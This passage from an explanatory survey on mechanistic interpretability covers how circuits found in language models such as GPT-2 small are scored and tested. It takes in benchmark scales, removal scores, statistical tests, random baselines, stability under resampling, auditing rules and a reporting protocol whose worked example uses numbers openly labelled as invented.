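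Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint in *Slaying the Hydra*, that MIB gives small circuits too little weight. MIB computes its areas on a linear scale of circuit size, so sizes up to 5% of the edges make up only a twentieth of the score. If one method's circuits go from recovering none of the model's performance to recovering all of it between 0.5% and 1% of the edges, and another's do so between 2% and 5%, the second method needs circuits about five times as large, but its CMD is only about 0.03 worse. A method that matches the model at 5% but overshoots by 10% at every size from 10% to 50% loses about 0.07.

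*Slaying the Hydra* replaces the linear scale with a logarithmic one, on which the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. This clearly separates the two methods in the example, but it also increases the reward for a small circuit that works by a shortcut. Neither scale measures whether a small circuit is the mechanism the model uses.

Both of MIB's scores run the circuit alone, so neither measures how much the intact model depends on it. *Slaying the Hydra* adds a removal score, called kill. Let $Y(S)$ be the average logit difference after patching corrupted values into the heads in $S$, and let $A$ be the set of all heads:

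$$\text{kill}(C) = \frac{Y(\varnothing) - Y(C)}{Y(\varnothing) - Y(A)}$$

A circuit can have a high kill score because it contains heads that the model needs for everything. A further score, called net, therefore subtracts the average damage to other tasks $j$, of which there are $n$:

$$\text{net}(C) = \min\{1, \text{kill}(C)\} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max\{0, \text{kill}_j(C)\}$$

If removing a circuit destroys 90% of the IOI behaviour and an average of 30% of the others, its net score is 0.6. The limit of 1 stops a circuit from gaining extra credit when removing it does more damage than removing every head, as happens with the 26 IOI heads and ABC prompts.

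The same work introduces JuntaLearner, a discovery method that patches whole sets of heads and holds some later heads at their normal values so that they cannot compensate. In GPT-2 small, patching the backup name movers as a group lowers the logit difference by 0.74, while patching the name movers lowers it by only 0.14. With later heads held in place, the drops are 0.60 for the backup name movers and 1.16 for the name movers. JuntaLearner had better kill and net scores than gradient-based methods on five tasks in three models, partly because it usually trains to maximise the effect of removal, which is what kill measures. It also had a better CMD than one recent competing method on MIB's public test set, and that evidence is more independent.

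### When the score picks the worse circuit

Scoring by behaviour also assumes that the more faithful of two circuits is the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested this with pairs of equal-sized circuits. It scored each circuit by its KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, then measured how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score agrees with the model less often on the new prompts.

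The score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits that ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a mask-training method found for four tasks. It also misranked some pairs made by editing InterpBench's known circuits, so the errors do not come only from poor searches. For circuits made by editing the published greater-than circuit, the error rate was 4.4% when the ablation replaced activations with values from other prompts and 53.4% when it replaced them with zeros.

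Some of these reversals must come from the difference between the two measures, because a small shift in probabilities can change the top answer while a larger shift elsewhere can leave it unchanged. But restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of the 100 persistent misrankings the researchers had chosen, so the altered conditions inside the ablated model also contribute. The published IOI circuit did well on this test and gave the model's answer on 99% of the new prompts.

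### Statistical tests

A percentage has no natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced it with tests that a circuit can fail. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse. The tolerance was 0.1, so the circuit should win on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
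- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the model's score on each prompt should have no statistical relationship to its original score.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the score changes. Repeating this shows how much a useless edge changes the score. An edge of the circuit is unnecessary if removing it doesn't stand out from these changes.

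The tests covered two Tracr models and four circuits that people had found in trained models. One of these four, the induction circuit, completes repeated sequences in a small transformer.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
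| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two GPT-2 small circuits that researchers most often use as answer keys failed all three tests. A circuit that fails can still be useful. The equivalence test measures how often a circuit outperforms the model but not by how much, so a circuit that always falls 1% short of the model fails, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest passes. Passing equivalence or independence is also weak evidence, because a circuit passes when the data don't show a violation, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real violation.

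The minimality result is the easiest to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. A discovery method that left these edges out would have lower recall against the published circuit, even though the circuit it found would be smaller and nearly as faithful.

### Comparison with random circuits

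Shi and colleagues also used two looser tests that compare a circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, a circuit passes if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, at a 5% significance level. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96, because a circuit that truly beats only 90% would beat 95 or more about 6% of the time.

How a researcher draws random circuits affects how hard they are to beat. A few hundred edges chosen at random from GPT-2 small's 32,000 would mostly not connect the input to the output, so almost any connected circuit would do better. Shi and colleagues instead built their random circuits from complete paths and varied their size. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful even than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so chance doesn't explain their scores.

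The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one of the same size. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include the circuit's own edges, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage. Removing the IOI or greater-than circuit also did more damage than removing the whole model when the removed values were replaced with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that removal alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

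### Repeating the search

Comparing a circuit with random circuits tests whether it is better than chance, but not whether the same search would find it again. Méloux and colleagues reran a search on 100 resampled datasets and traced the instability of its results to single edges. On IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean) was often about 0.5. At 0.5, an edge with an average effect of 0.10 has a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. With EAP's estimates, the coefficient often exceeded 1. Researchers then average these noisy scores and apply a cut-off, so a small change in the prompts can move many edges in or out of the circuit.

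The table gives the average edge overlap for each way of changing the data. It also gives the error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree.

| Change to the data | Overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 56% | 44% |
| New prompts of the same general kind | 79% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 80% | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling the prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did, possibly because a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, with some repeated. Circuits were also less stable in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

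Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap and the variation in error over at least 100 resamples, and how the circuit changes with the search settings and the strength of the corruption. They note that their overlap measure treats all edges as equally important, so changes in minor edges could lower it even when the core of the circuit is stable. Unstable results don't prove that a task has several circuits, because some of the variation comes from small samples and rough estimates.

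Faithfulness measured on a single prompt is even less reliable. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), it rises and falls sharply as a circuit gains edges. A circuit can match the model on one prompt by accident, just as a badly fitted curve can cross the true one at a single point.

### Rules for auditing

These tests help only if researchers run them and describe them well enough for others to check. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, from which the field could develop shared guidelines. Their example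 rules for circuits include these:

- State in advance how closely the circuit must match the model.
- Show that changes inside the circuit affect the behaviour and changes outside it do not.
- Publish the ablation, thresholds, data and code.
- Rerun the method on a model with scrambled weights, and reject the explanation if it survives.

These are proposals that have not been adopted as standards. With a strict tolerance, the IOI circuit would fail the second rule, because patching the 118 heads outside it lowers the logit difference by more than a third.

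Lan and colleagues also tried an automatic check, in which a language model reads a written explanation and marks whether it gives evidence on points such as sufficiency, necessity, held-out data and random baselines. A toy IOI explanation satisfied most of the points but did not cover multiple initialisations or ties between equally good edges. Because the model is given only the text, an explanation with invented results could pass. Lan and colleagues say that guidelines should not become a definitive test of correctness.

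The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audited ten studies, including the original IOI and ACDC papers, and argues that researchers should state the assumptions their causal claims rest on. Software such as CircuitKIT, by Seth and colleagues, can automate some of the routine work.

### A protocol for reporting a circuit's share

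The following steps combine these safeguards for a circuit's share of the logit difference:

1. **Formula.** Give the circuit's and the model's average logit differences as well as the percentage. Say whether the formula subtracts a baseline and whether it averages before or after dividing. Don't cap the result.
2. **Ablation.** Name the replacement values, the level of detail, the token positions and anything left intact. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept 67 heads and the late MLPs and replaced the other heads' outputs at the final position with averages from ordinary text. The model's margin for the right answer, measured in log-probability, fell from 1.13 to about −0.8, so the circuit retained nothing under that ablation.
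3. **Held-out prompts.** Use one set of prompts to find the circuit, another to choose its size and settings, and a third to calculate the share. The third set should include new names and templates.
4. **Random baseline.** Score at least 100 random circuits of the same size, built from paths that connect the input to the output.
5. **Removal test.** Ablate the circuit, leave the rest running, and compare the damage with that from ablating every head. Measure the damage to a few unrelated tasks too.
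6. **Spread over prompts.** Report the median and a high percentile of the error as well as the average, and show the prompts on which the circuit does worst.
7. **Sensitivity.** Repeat the search on resampled prompts and recalculate the share under each ablation that other researchers could reasonably have chosen. A list of this kind is also what Mahale would require from a company that files a circuit with a regulator.

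A report on a 900-edge IOI circuit might then give the following results, with numbers invented for illustration. On 1,100 held-out prompts, with values from ABC prompts on all other edges, the circuit's average logit difference is 2.9, which is 83% of the model's 3.5. The circuit does better than 98 of 100 random circuits. Removing it lowers the model's logit difference to 0.7, a drop of 80%. When the other edges are set to average values instead, the circuit recovers 118% of the model's logit difference, and when they are set to zero it recovers 41%, so the 83% holds only for ABC values. Circuits found on 100 resampled datasets have 62% of their edges in common on average, below the 80% that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for a stable circuit. The researcher should therefore describe only the edges that nearly every search returned as parts of the mechanism, and calculate the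 percentage recovered by those edges separately.
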